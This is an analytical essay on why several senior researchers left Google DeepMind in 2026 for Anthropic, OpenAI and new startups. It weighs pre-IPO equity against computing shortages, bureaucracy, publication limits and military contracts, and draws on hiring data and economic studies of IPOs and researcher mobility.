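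Google offered Anna Goldie more computing power to stay, but she left and co-founded Ricursive Intelligence. She said she had about as much computing power there as Google had offered, so the amount can't have been her reason for leaving. She said she valued being able to make decisions without asking "10 layers above me for permission". As a founder she presumably also got a large stake in her company, so her case doesn't show that she would have left for that freedom alone.

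These accounts are hard to apply to the four researchers. Dai and Goldie left to start companies, and founders have an interest in presenting startups as better places to work. Dai was also pursuing a project outside Google's main priorities, whereas Shazeer co-led Gemini, the main priority. But Ioannis Antonoglou, who worked on Gemini before leaving in 2024, felt that Google was giving too little computing power to post-training, the stage in which developers refine a model after its initial training.

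The best evidence that any of the four had a reason other than equity to leave is still Julia Love's report that Google had moved computing power from one of Shazeer's projects to London. The evidence would be stronger if anyone had reported how much computing power he lost, or whether he had already been talking to OpenAI. No comparable report exists for Jumper, Adler or Pritzel.

CNBC reported in August that Google allocates computing capacity years in advance but can change its priorities with little notice, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind's talent drain likely comes down to chip shortages*. An allocation that can change suddenly may be harder on researchers than a small but reliable one, because they can't plan a long project around chips they might lose.

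Google disputes that it neglects its researchers. It told Bloomberg that it had a "rigorous, ongoing process" for giving computing power to the most important priorities, including long-term research. In an October podcast interview, Pichai said that DeepMind's frontier research got computing capacity first, even when this limited cloud sales, according to EconoTimes' *Google Gives Google DeepMind Compute Priority as 2027 Cloud Capacity Tightens*. Even if so, many researchers could still be short of computing power, since a lab can use nearly all of its allocation to train the next Gemini.

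Google also responded to the departures by pointing to the depth of its staff. Samira Khan, a DeepMind employee quoted by Business Insider, made the same point on X, but added that having so many talented people led to "incredible internal competition for resources". Having many strong researchers helps Google withstand the loss of a prominent one, but it also makes computing power harder to get for everyone who stays.

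Anthropic rents TPUs from Google Cloud, so a researcher who left Google because of the chip shortage could end up training models on the same kind of hardware. But Anthropic has no search engine or general cloud business to supply, so it can devote most of its capacity to its models.

### A narrower focus and more freedom

Micah Hill-Smith, who runs the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, told Nolan that having the best model was "pretty existential" for OpenAI and Anthropic, while Google could do very well in AI without it. A researcher who improves a model at either lab can therefore expect the whole company to care.

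Google's size also slows decisions. Kahn reports that current and former staff routinely describe its culture as bureaucratic and highly risk-averse. A July column in Advisor Perspectives (2026) blamed conflicting incentives for Google's array of competing AI coding tools. It quoted the former product director of Jules, one of these tools, who had recently left for OpenAI and spoke of "a systems problem" at Google.

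This complaint fits Shazeer particularly well. Google's caution over his chatbot had frustrated him before he first left. Kahn writes that Shazeer is thought to have written an anonymous memo at the time calling the company too slow and bureaucratic, and the people Kahn spoke to in 2026 felt the criticism still applied. Shazeer knew what Google was like when he came back, but the money from the Character.AI deal may have made the bureaucracy easier to accept.

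Jumper may have left for scientific reasons. Kahn, who had interviewed him many times over four years, wrote that he did not seem to be motivated mainly by money. Amodei had recently said that Anthropic intended to do more in biology, and Kahn thought Jumper's hiring was part of that plan. This is only an interviewer's impression, but nobody has published even that much about what Adler or Pritzel wanted. Kahn thought money was an unlikely explanation for the departures, although he also called it the simplest one, so he disagreed with Business Insider more than that phrase suggests.

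DeepMind had become less attractive to people who wanted to do open-ended science. The Financial Times reported in July that DeepMind had reassigned most of the original AlphaFold authors over the previous year, some to Gemini-related projects and others to scientific work such as enzyme design and nuclear fusion. According to Nolan, the newspaper reported in 2025 that DeepMind had introduced a tougher review for research papers and a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive ones.

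Scientists give up pay for the freedom to take part in open science, for example by publishing, according to the economist Scott Stern's *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004). Stern surveyed biologists finishing postdoctoral positions about their job offers and found that employers who allowed this freedom tended to offer lower pay.

Stern compared several offers made to the same person. Suppose one biologist can earn $100,000 in a job that doesn't allow publishing or $85,000 in one that does, and a more accomplished biologist can earn $130,000 or $115,000. If the first takes the job without publishing and the second takes the job with it, comparing their salaries makes it appear that the freedom to publish raises pay by $15,000. Comparing each person's own two offers shows that it lowers pay by $15,000. In Stern's data, too, the trade-off appeared only when he compared offers made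 to the same person, and it held when he left out academic jobs.

His biologists were at the start of their careers and were not choosing between awards worth millions of dollars, so we can't use the study to estimate how much pay a Nobel laureate would give up. But it is evidence against the idea that researchers simply go where the financial return is largest. It also suggests that researchers who had accepted lower pay for the freedom to publish would want more money once DeepMind's stricter rules reduced that freedom.

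A wish to do open-ended science better explains leaving Google to found a company than leaving to join OpenAI or Anthropic. Both labs sell products and keep much of their most valuable research secret, so a researcher who objected to commercial work or publication limits would have similar objections there. Founding a company, as David Silver and Jeff Dean did, offers more control over what to study.

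### Roles and colleagues

A new job can also offer more interesting responsibilities. Shazeer's new role in model architecture matches his best-known work. He already had influence at Google as co-lead of Gemini, but he may have preferred to concentrate on architecture rather than share responsibility for an entire family of models.

Researchers also follow people they like working with. Axios noted that one or two key hires can bring in more, and that a major departure can prompt others. Adler and Pritzel had worked with Jumper on AlphaFold and chose the same new employer within days of his announcement. That could explain why they went to Anthropic and not OpenAI. But the three may have decided separately for similar reasons, and Jumper's year of garden leave meant they would not be working with him at first.

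### Leadership and values

Some DeepMind staff had lost confidence in their leaders. One engineer told Nolan that they had never seen Hassabis walk around the part of the office where the Gemini team worked, and a former employee compared him unfavourably with Amodei. Google replied that Hassabis was frequently in the London office. On 5 August, Hassabis stepped down as DeepMind's chief executive to become its chairman, and Koray Kavukcuoglu, who is based in California, took over daily operations.

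That change came too late to cause the June departures, but staff had heard rumours for months that power was moving from London to Google's Californian headquarters. Google denied this. Jumper, Adler and Pritzel all worked in London, so they may have shared the worry. Shazeer reportedly had the opposite complaint, that he had lost computing power to a team in London. If both accounts are right, discontent at Google was widespread, but the four did not all have the same complaint.

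Google's military work caused more open conflict. In April 2026 the company agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful government purpose. More than 580 employees signed a letter urging Pichai to reconsider, and in May a group of London staff began campaigning for union recognition. Anthropic had refused to drop its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and the Pentagon responded by labelling the company a supply-chain risk.

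A researcher who objected to the Pentagon deal would therefore have had a clear reason to choose Anthropic over Google. That objection can't explain Shazeer's move, because OpenAI had signed a similar agreement. No one has reported that Jumper, Adler or Pritzel opposed the deal, and Nolan writes that many DeepMind employees barely noticed it.

### How equity and dissatisfaction can act together

Besides giving up stock, a researcher who leaves a job has to part with colleagues, learn new systems and perhaps spend months on garden leave. Suppose, using invented figures, that a researcher would put up with all that for $4 million and would pay $2 million to escape Google's computing shortage. Moving would gain them $3 million in equity, after subtracting what they gave up at Google.

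| What the new job offers | Benefit | Cost of moving | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| More equity only | $3 million | $4 million | −$1 million (stay) |
| More computing power only | $2 million | $4 million | −$2 million (stay) |
| Both | $5 million | $4 million | +$1 million (leave) |

Google could keep this researcher either by adding a little over $1 million of stock or by fixing most of the computing shortage, so neither equity nor the shortage alone explains the move.

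The two motives are also hard to separate because they can come from the same belief. A researcher who thinks Google is falling behind will find the work there less rewarding and expect Anthropic's shares to rise faster than Alphabet's. Someone who trusts Anthropic's leaders will be more willing to work for them and to hold most of their own wealth in Anthropic stock.

An approaching IPO can also lead researchers to act on an old complaint. Someone who has been frustrated for two years can always wait another few months, but waiting becomes costly if the new employer's share price is likely to jump when it lists. In that case, the person wanted to leave because of the frustration and chose June because of the equity.

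Stern could measure the trade-off because the biologists he studied had some offers with better pay and others with more freedom. OpenAI and Anthropic may have offered the four researchers both, so we can't tell from their acceptance which they valued more. The offers they turned down would be better evidence. If Jumper had refused a larger package from Meta, for example, that would suggest that the work at Anthropic mattered more to him than the money. No one has published what other offers any of the four received.

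## Do records of researchers' moves point to equity as the cause?

Data on other researchers' moves provide another test of the equity explanation. If the coming IPOs were drawing people to OpenAI and Anthropic, moves to the two companies should have become more common as the listings approached. They should also have outnumbered moves to similar employers with no upcoming IPO, after adjusting for how many people each was hiring. The attraction should have weakened once a company had listed, since new recruits then receive shares at the market price, as they do at Google.

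Anthropic's shares could still outpace Alphabet's for years after a November 2026 IPO, and a researcher who expected that would have a financial reason to join even after the listing. Steady recruiting after the IPO therefore wouldn't rule out equity as a motive, although a drop would support the IPO explanation.

### Where researchers leaving DeepMind went

The most detailed workforce data come from Zeki Data, a British company whose findings Nolan reported in August. Zeki used public information to track 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering roles at 10 companies. It left out managers and executives, so it may not have counted Shazeer and Jumper, who were both vice presidents.

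| Company | Share of DeepMind leavers, past 12 months | Arrivals per departure | Yearly staff growth since 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 25% | 22 (2025) | 152% |
| Meta | 21% | 3 (2025) | Not given |
| OpenAI | 14% | 5.7 (2025) | 97% |
| Google DeepMind | – | 2 (third quarter of 2026) | 27% |

Anthropic and OpenAI together hired 39% of the DeepMind leavers, nearly twice Meta's share, which fits the equity explanation. But Meta, which has been listed since 2012, still attracted more of them than OpenAI did. Tom Hurd, Zeki's founder, said Microsoft was also taking some of DeepMind's share of European hiring. The staff Nolan interviewed said Meta and Microsoft were making cash-heavy offers, so moves to those companies suggest that money mattered, but not that pre-IPO equity did.

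The shares are also weak evidence of each company's appeal unless we know how many jobs it had to fill. Suppose 100 researchers left DeepMind in a year when Anthropic hired 1,000 researchers and Meta hired 600 (both invented figures). The 25 who went to Anthropic would be 2.5% of its recruits, and the 21 who went to Meta would be 3.5%. Relative to its total hiring, Meta would have recruited more heavily from DeepMind, despite having no IPO to offer.

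Zeki's destination figures cover only 12 months, so they can't show whether moves to Anthropic and OpenAI rose as the IPOs approached. The longest comparison is DeepMind's ratio of arrivals to departures, which fell from about 12 to 1 in the second quarter of 2023 to about 2 to 1 in the third quarter of 2026. That decline could have begun well before either company planned an IPO, and it could also have come from slower hiring. A lab that hires 120 people and loses 10 has a ratio of 12 to 1, which falls to 2 to 1 if departures rise to 60 or if hiring drops to 20.

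DeepMind's share of research and engineering hires across Europe, the Middle East and Africa also fell, from 49% in 2022–23 to 18.6% in 2025–26. Zeki found that Anthropic and the French AI company Mistral gained most from the decline. But this measure counts people hired from anywhere, so rapid expansion by rivals would lower DeepMind's share even if none of its staff left.

Zeki found that 13 of the AlphaFold 2 paper's 29 named authors have left DeepMind. The paper came out in 2021, so those departures are spread over about five years. In an earlier study, the venture capital firm SignalFire found that 78% of DeepMind's recruits were still there after two years. At that rate, a team of 29 would lose about 13 people in five years. The AlphaFold researchers therefore left at roughly the normal rate, although long-serving staff usually leave less often than recent recruits.

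### The eleven-to-one ratio

The Decoder's June item on the departures gave the IPO explanation and then immediately said that DeepMind engineers switched to Anthropic eleven times more often than Anthropic engineers switched to DeepMind. It credited the figure to SignalFire but gave no date for it, and the figure was by then 13 months old.

SignalFire (2025) published the "nearly 11:1" ratio on 20 May 2025, and Fortune reported it two weeks later. The firm used data from LinkedIn profiles. Its analysis of staff retention at AI labs covered 2023 and 2024, so the moves behind the ratio probably date from those years too. SignalFire (2026) published its next annual report on 22 June, in the middle of the Google departures, but did not include a new ratio.

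The IPO preparations of 2026 can't have caused an imbalance that already existed in early 2025. To show that they made it larger, SignalFire would have to find a ratio well above eleven to one for 2026. The earlier moves could still have had a broader financial motive, since researchers who joined Anthropic in 2023 or 2024 received equity in a fast-growing private company and may have hoped for an IPO even if none was in sight.

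SignalFire's other results make equity look less decisive. Engineers moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, rather than the other way, by a ratio of eight to one. OpenAI's staff already had equity in a private AI company, so wanting such equity doesn't easily explain their moves. Anthropic was smaller and may have had more room to grow, but SignalFire credited its culture, the independence it gave researchers and Claude's popularity among developers. SignalFire did not measure how much any of these factors mattered.

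OpenAI also kept a smaller share of its recruits than DeepMind did. SignalFire found that 67% were still there after two years, compared with 78% at DeepMind and 80% at Anthropic. If pre-IPO equity were the main reason researchers stay, OpenAI should have kept a larger share than DeepMind, which is part of a listed company.

Differences in size and hiring can produce a lopsided ratio of moves between two employers even when neither is more attractive. SignalFire acknowledged part of this, noting that DeepMind had a larger and longer-serving team. For example, a large lab might have 5,000 engineers and hire 1,500 a year, while a small lab has 500 engineers and hires 800. If each recruits from the other in proportion to the other's size, 12.5% of the small lab's recruits might come from the large lab and 1.25% of the large lab's recruits from the small one. Each year, 100 engineers would then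 move from the large lab to the small one, and about 19 would move the other way.

| Direction of move | People per year | Share of the engineers at the lab they leave |
|---|---|---|
| Large lab to small lab | 100 | 2% |
| Small lab to large lab | About 19 | 3.75% |

More than five people move from the large lab to the small one for each person who moves the other way, yet an engineer at the small lab is almost twice as likely to switch as one at the large lab. SignalFire wrote that engineers were "more likely" to move to Anthropic, but it is unclear whether the firm was counting people or comparing each engineer's chance of moving.

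With this kind of neutral recruiting, the ratio of people moving depends only on how fast each lab hires relative to its size:

*ratio = (small lab's hires ÷ its staff) ÷ (large lab's hires ÷ its staff)*

In the example, that is 160% ÷ 30%, or about 5.3. Using Zeki's growth rates in place of the real companies' hiring rates gives 152% ÷ 27%, or about 5.6. If SignalFire was counting people, Anthropic's faster growth alone could produce about half of the eleven-to-one ratio. That would leave engineers favouring Anthropic by about two to one, for reasons that might include equity. This estimate is rough because Zeki and SignalFire studied different groups and periods, and growth rates leave out people hired to replace leavers.

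The same problem would affect any new ratio for 2026. SignalFire's latest report found that hiring at 12 large technology companies, including Alphabet, was 25% below its 2019 level. If Google has fewer openings, fewer people can move there from Anthropic, however many want to.

### Moves that fit the IPO explanation less well

Many researchers left Google for companies that had no IPO in sight. One is David Silver's Ineffable Intelligence, which raised $1.1 billion in its first funding round. Another is Reflection AI, co-founded by Ioannis Antonoglou and Misha Laskin, both from DeepMind. Hurd said that many more researchers than usual were setting up their own companies and taking friends with them.

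Leaving to found a startup is consistent with a general desire for equity, because founders hold large stakes, but it is equally consistent with a desire for independence. The timing of these departures has little to do with an IPO, because a founder may wait many years for one and most startups never go public.

Some researchers moved in the opposite direction, from private companies to listed ones. Shazeer did so when he returned to Google in 2024. Axios notes that Safe Superintelligence, the startup founded by former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, lost its chief executive to Meta in 2025. But several of Meta's expensive recruits soon left, at least one of them for OpenAI. High pay at a listed company can evidently attract researchers without keeping them for long.

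Records of moves can also suggest a motive that the person denies or never mentions. Lilian Weng, a co-founder of Thinking Machines, left the startup in the summer of 2026 and, according to The Information, rejoined OpenAI. A database would count this as a move to a company preparing an IPO, but Weng said being a co-founder was harming her health and that she wanted a more focused job.

OpenAI was also losing people, even though its staff had pre-IPO equity. *OpenAI loses safety chief as leadership turnover continues ahead of IPO* (Chang, 2026) reported on 9 July that one of the company's top safety and policy executives would leave later that month. Several other former staff had already gone to Anthropic. Those moves could fit an equity motive if people expected Anthropic's shares to do better, but they also fit a preference for Anthropic's approach to safety.

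Researchers also left Anthropic shortly before its IPO. Jacob Coxon resigned in September, warning that AI companies were "gambling with our lives" (Nolan, 2026). Any unvested equity would have given him a reason to stay. His resignation is a clear case of values outweighing money, but it doesn't show how common such cases are.

On 5 November, two weeks before Anthropic's listing, the Chinese site TMTPost's *Cat Wu入职OpenAI，Anthropic上市前突现核心离职潮* reported that three people had left the team behind Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, within a fortnight. One of them, product head Cat Wu, joined OpenAI. An employee with vested equity could leave before the listing and still benefit from it, while also receiving new pre-IPO equity at OpenAI. Wu's terms are not public, so her move could count for or against the equity explanation.

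Even a clear rise in moves during 2026 would have more than one possible cause. Axios reported that some researchers feared losing their bargaining power as AI took over more of the work of developing new models. That fear would give them a reason to seek a better deal soon, whether from a company about to go public or from Meta.

### What happened to staff after earlier IPOs

Research on older technology companies gives some idea of how going public affects a workforce. *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?*, by the economist Shai Bernstein (2015), compared companies that completed an IPO with companies that filed for one but withdrew. It covered nearly 2,000 companies that did one or the other between 1985 and 2003, according to Andrews (2013).

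Simply comparing companies before and after an IPO would be misleading. Many list soon after a breakthrough, when their research is unusually strong, and that research would probably weaken afterwards anyway. Comparing them with companies that withdrew their IPOs helps, because those companies had reached a similar stage. But some may have withdrawn because their research was going badly.

Bernstein therefore used how the Nasdaq stock index moved in the two months after each filing. Companies were more likely to withdraw if the index fell, and a brief fall should have had little other effect on their research over the next five years. Suppose falls in the index make companies 10 percentage points less likely to list, and the share of their inventors who later leave is 1 point lower. If the falls affect departures only by preventing listings, listing raises departures by 1 ÷ 0.10, or 10 percentage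 points.

To check the method, Bernstein looked at index movements after companies had decided whether to list. These later movements did not predict the quality of subsequent research, which supports the assumption that the earlier movements affected research quality only by influencing the decision to list.

Bernstein found that going public reduced the quality of a company's patents by about 40%, measured by how often later patents cited them. The number of patents did not change. He also used patent records to follow inventors between companies. His 2011 draft of *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?* gives these estimates of how completing an IPO affected inventors' moves over the following five years.

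| Group | Definition | Effect of going public |
|---|---|---|
| Leavers | Patented at the company before the filing and at another one afterwards | 18% more likely |
| Late leavers | First patented elsewhere at least three years after the filing | 27.5% more likely |
| Newcomers | Patented elsewhere before the filing and first patented at the company afterwards | 38.8% more likely |
| Late newcomers | First patented at the company at least three years after the filing | 35% more likely |

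Inventors who left newly listed companies had produced more-cited patents before the IPO than those who stayed. The exact percentages in the table need some caution, since the estimated fall in patent quality changed from about 50% in the draft to 40% in the published paper. The published paper kept the main findings about inventors, and Bernstein's *Innovator's Dilemma* (2017) repeats the 18% figure for leavers.

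The rise in newcomers does not fit well with the idea that companies become less attractive to recruits after they list. A company can use the money from its IPO to hire more people, and it can pay them in shares that are easy to sell. For many researchers, being able to sell their shares easily may outweigh missing a possible jump in value at the IPO. Listing could also attract cautious people who would never have accepted shares in a private company.

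Sudden wealth is one explanation for the departures. As Bernstein notes, Google warned in its 2004 IPO prospectus that key employees whose options had fully vested might not have "sufficient financial incentives to stay". Another is that listed companies become more cautious and commercial, which drives away people who like riskier research.

One of Bernstein's results favours the second explanation. Inventors were less likely to leave newly listed companies whose chief executive also chaired the board and could more easily resist pressure from investors. Staff at those companies also became rich when they listed, so wealth alone doesn't easily explain the difference. But Bernstein could not rule out weaker financial incentives for inventors as another cause.

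A later paper, *IPOs, Human Capital, and Labor Reallocation* (Babina, Ouimet and Zarutskie, 2020), applied the same Nasdaq method to US Census data on employees, not just inventors. It found that going public increased departures to important jobs at startups by more than five percentage points, with the strongest effects at high-tech companies and among younger and better-paid staff. That estimate is surprisingly large, since only 2.3% of employees on average made such a move within three years of a filing, so the direction of the effect is more trustworthy than its size.

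Babina and colleagues also found that newly listed companies grew faster and gave new recruits bigger pay rises, while earnings growth did not change significantly for staff who had joined before the IPO. This again suggests that a listing can make recruiting easier, even as some existing staff leave.

Anthropic differs from the companies in these studies in ways that could change the result. It was already worth more than a trillion dollars, far more than most of them were when they listed. It also patents much less of its research than a typical technology company did in the 1990s, so future researchers would need other ways to track its staff.

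### Anthropic's first weeks as a listed company

On the day Anthropic listed, Stephanie Palazzolo of The Information asked in *Will Anthropic’s IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?* whether the company's newly rich staff would leave. Anthropic had already told investors in its IPO filing that its dependence on key staff was a risk, as Human Resources Director reported in *Anthropic IPO filing flags talent and AI vendor risks for HR leaders* (2026).

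Early staff, who hold by far the most equity, are the freest to leave. But the investor Paul Kedrosky estimated that Anthropic's median employee had been there for only about nine months, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus* (2026). If grants vest in yearly steps, at least half of the staff owned none of their initial grant when the company listed and would have lost all of it by leaving.

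There is little evidence from the weeks after the IPO. On 25 November, Sina's *Anthropic刚上市就遭 “失血”！Claude Code核心再传跳槽OpenAI* (2026) relayed an unconfirmed report that Thariq Shihipar, an engineer on Claude Code, was going to OpenAI. Shihipar had left Anthropic before the IPO, although the headline says the company was "losing blood" just after listing. Three days later, Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, reported that former employees thought the company had at times struggled to preserve its safety-conscious culture as it grew to more than 5,000 people. If people do leave in 2027, that discontent may be as important a reason as their new wealth.

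Some departures would be normal even without an IPO. SignalFire found that 80% of Anthropic's recruits stayed for two years, which implies that about 10.6% left each year. At that rate, a company of 5,000 would lose roughly 10 people a week. An exodus would have to be much larger than that, and a list of well-known people who left wouldn't be enough to show one.

Anthropic was still recruiting after it listed. *Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies why they turned them down* (Fore, 2026) reported on 1 December that Amodei wanted recruits to explain their choice to the companies they had rejected. He clearly believes that something other than money can set Anthropic apart. But the report doesn't show how many people were joining, or whether DeepMind's researchers had become less interested in doing so since the IPO.

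It is too early to judge either departures or recruitment. Most of Anthropic's shares are still locked up, and many employees have a strong reason to wait for their next vesting date. Researchers joining or leaving may also need months to agree terms, work out their notice or serve garden leave. Bernstein followed companies for five years, and his estimate was larger for inventors who left late than for all leavers.

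OpenAI's later listing could provide a better test in 2027. If DeepMind's researchers joined Anthropic because of its approaching IPO, more of them should now choose OpenAI, which still has its IPO ahead. In Zeki's last count, taken before either company listed, 25% of leavers went to Anthropic and 14% to OpenAI. A shift towards OpenAI would support the IPO explanation, unless OpenAI was just hiring faster. If Anthropic kept its lead, its work, culture or expected growth would look more important than the listing.
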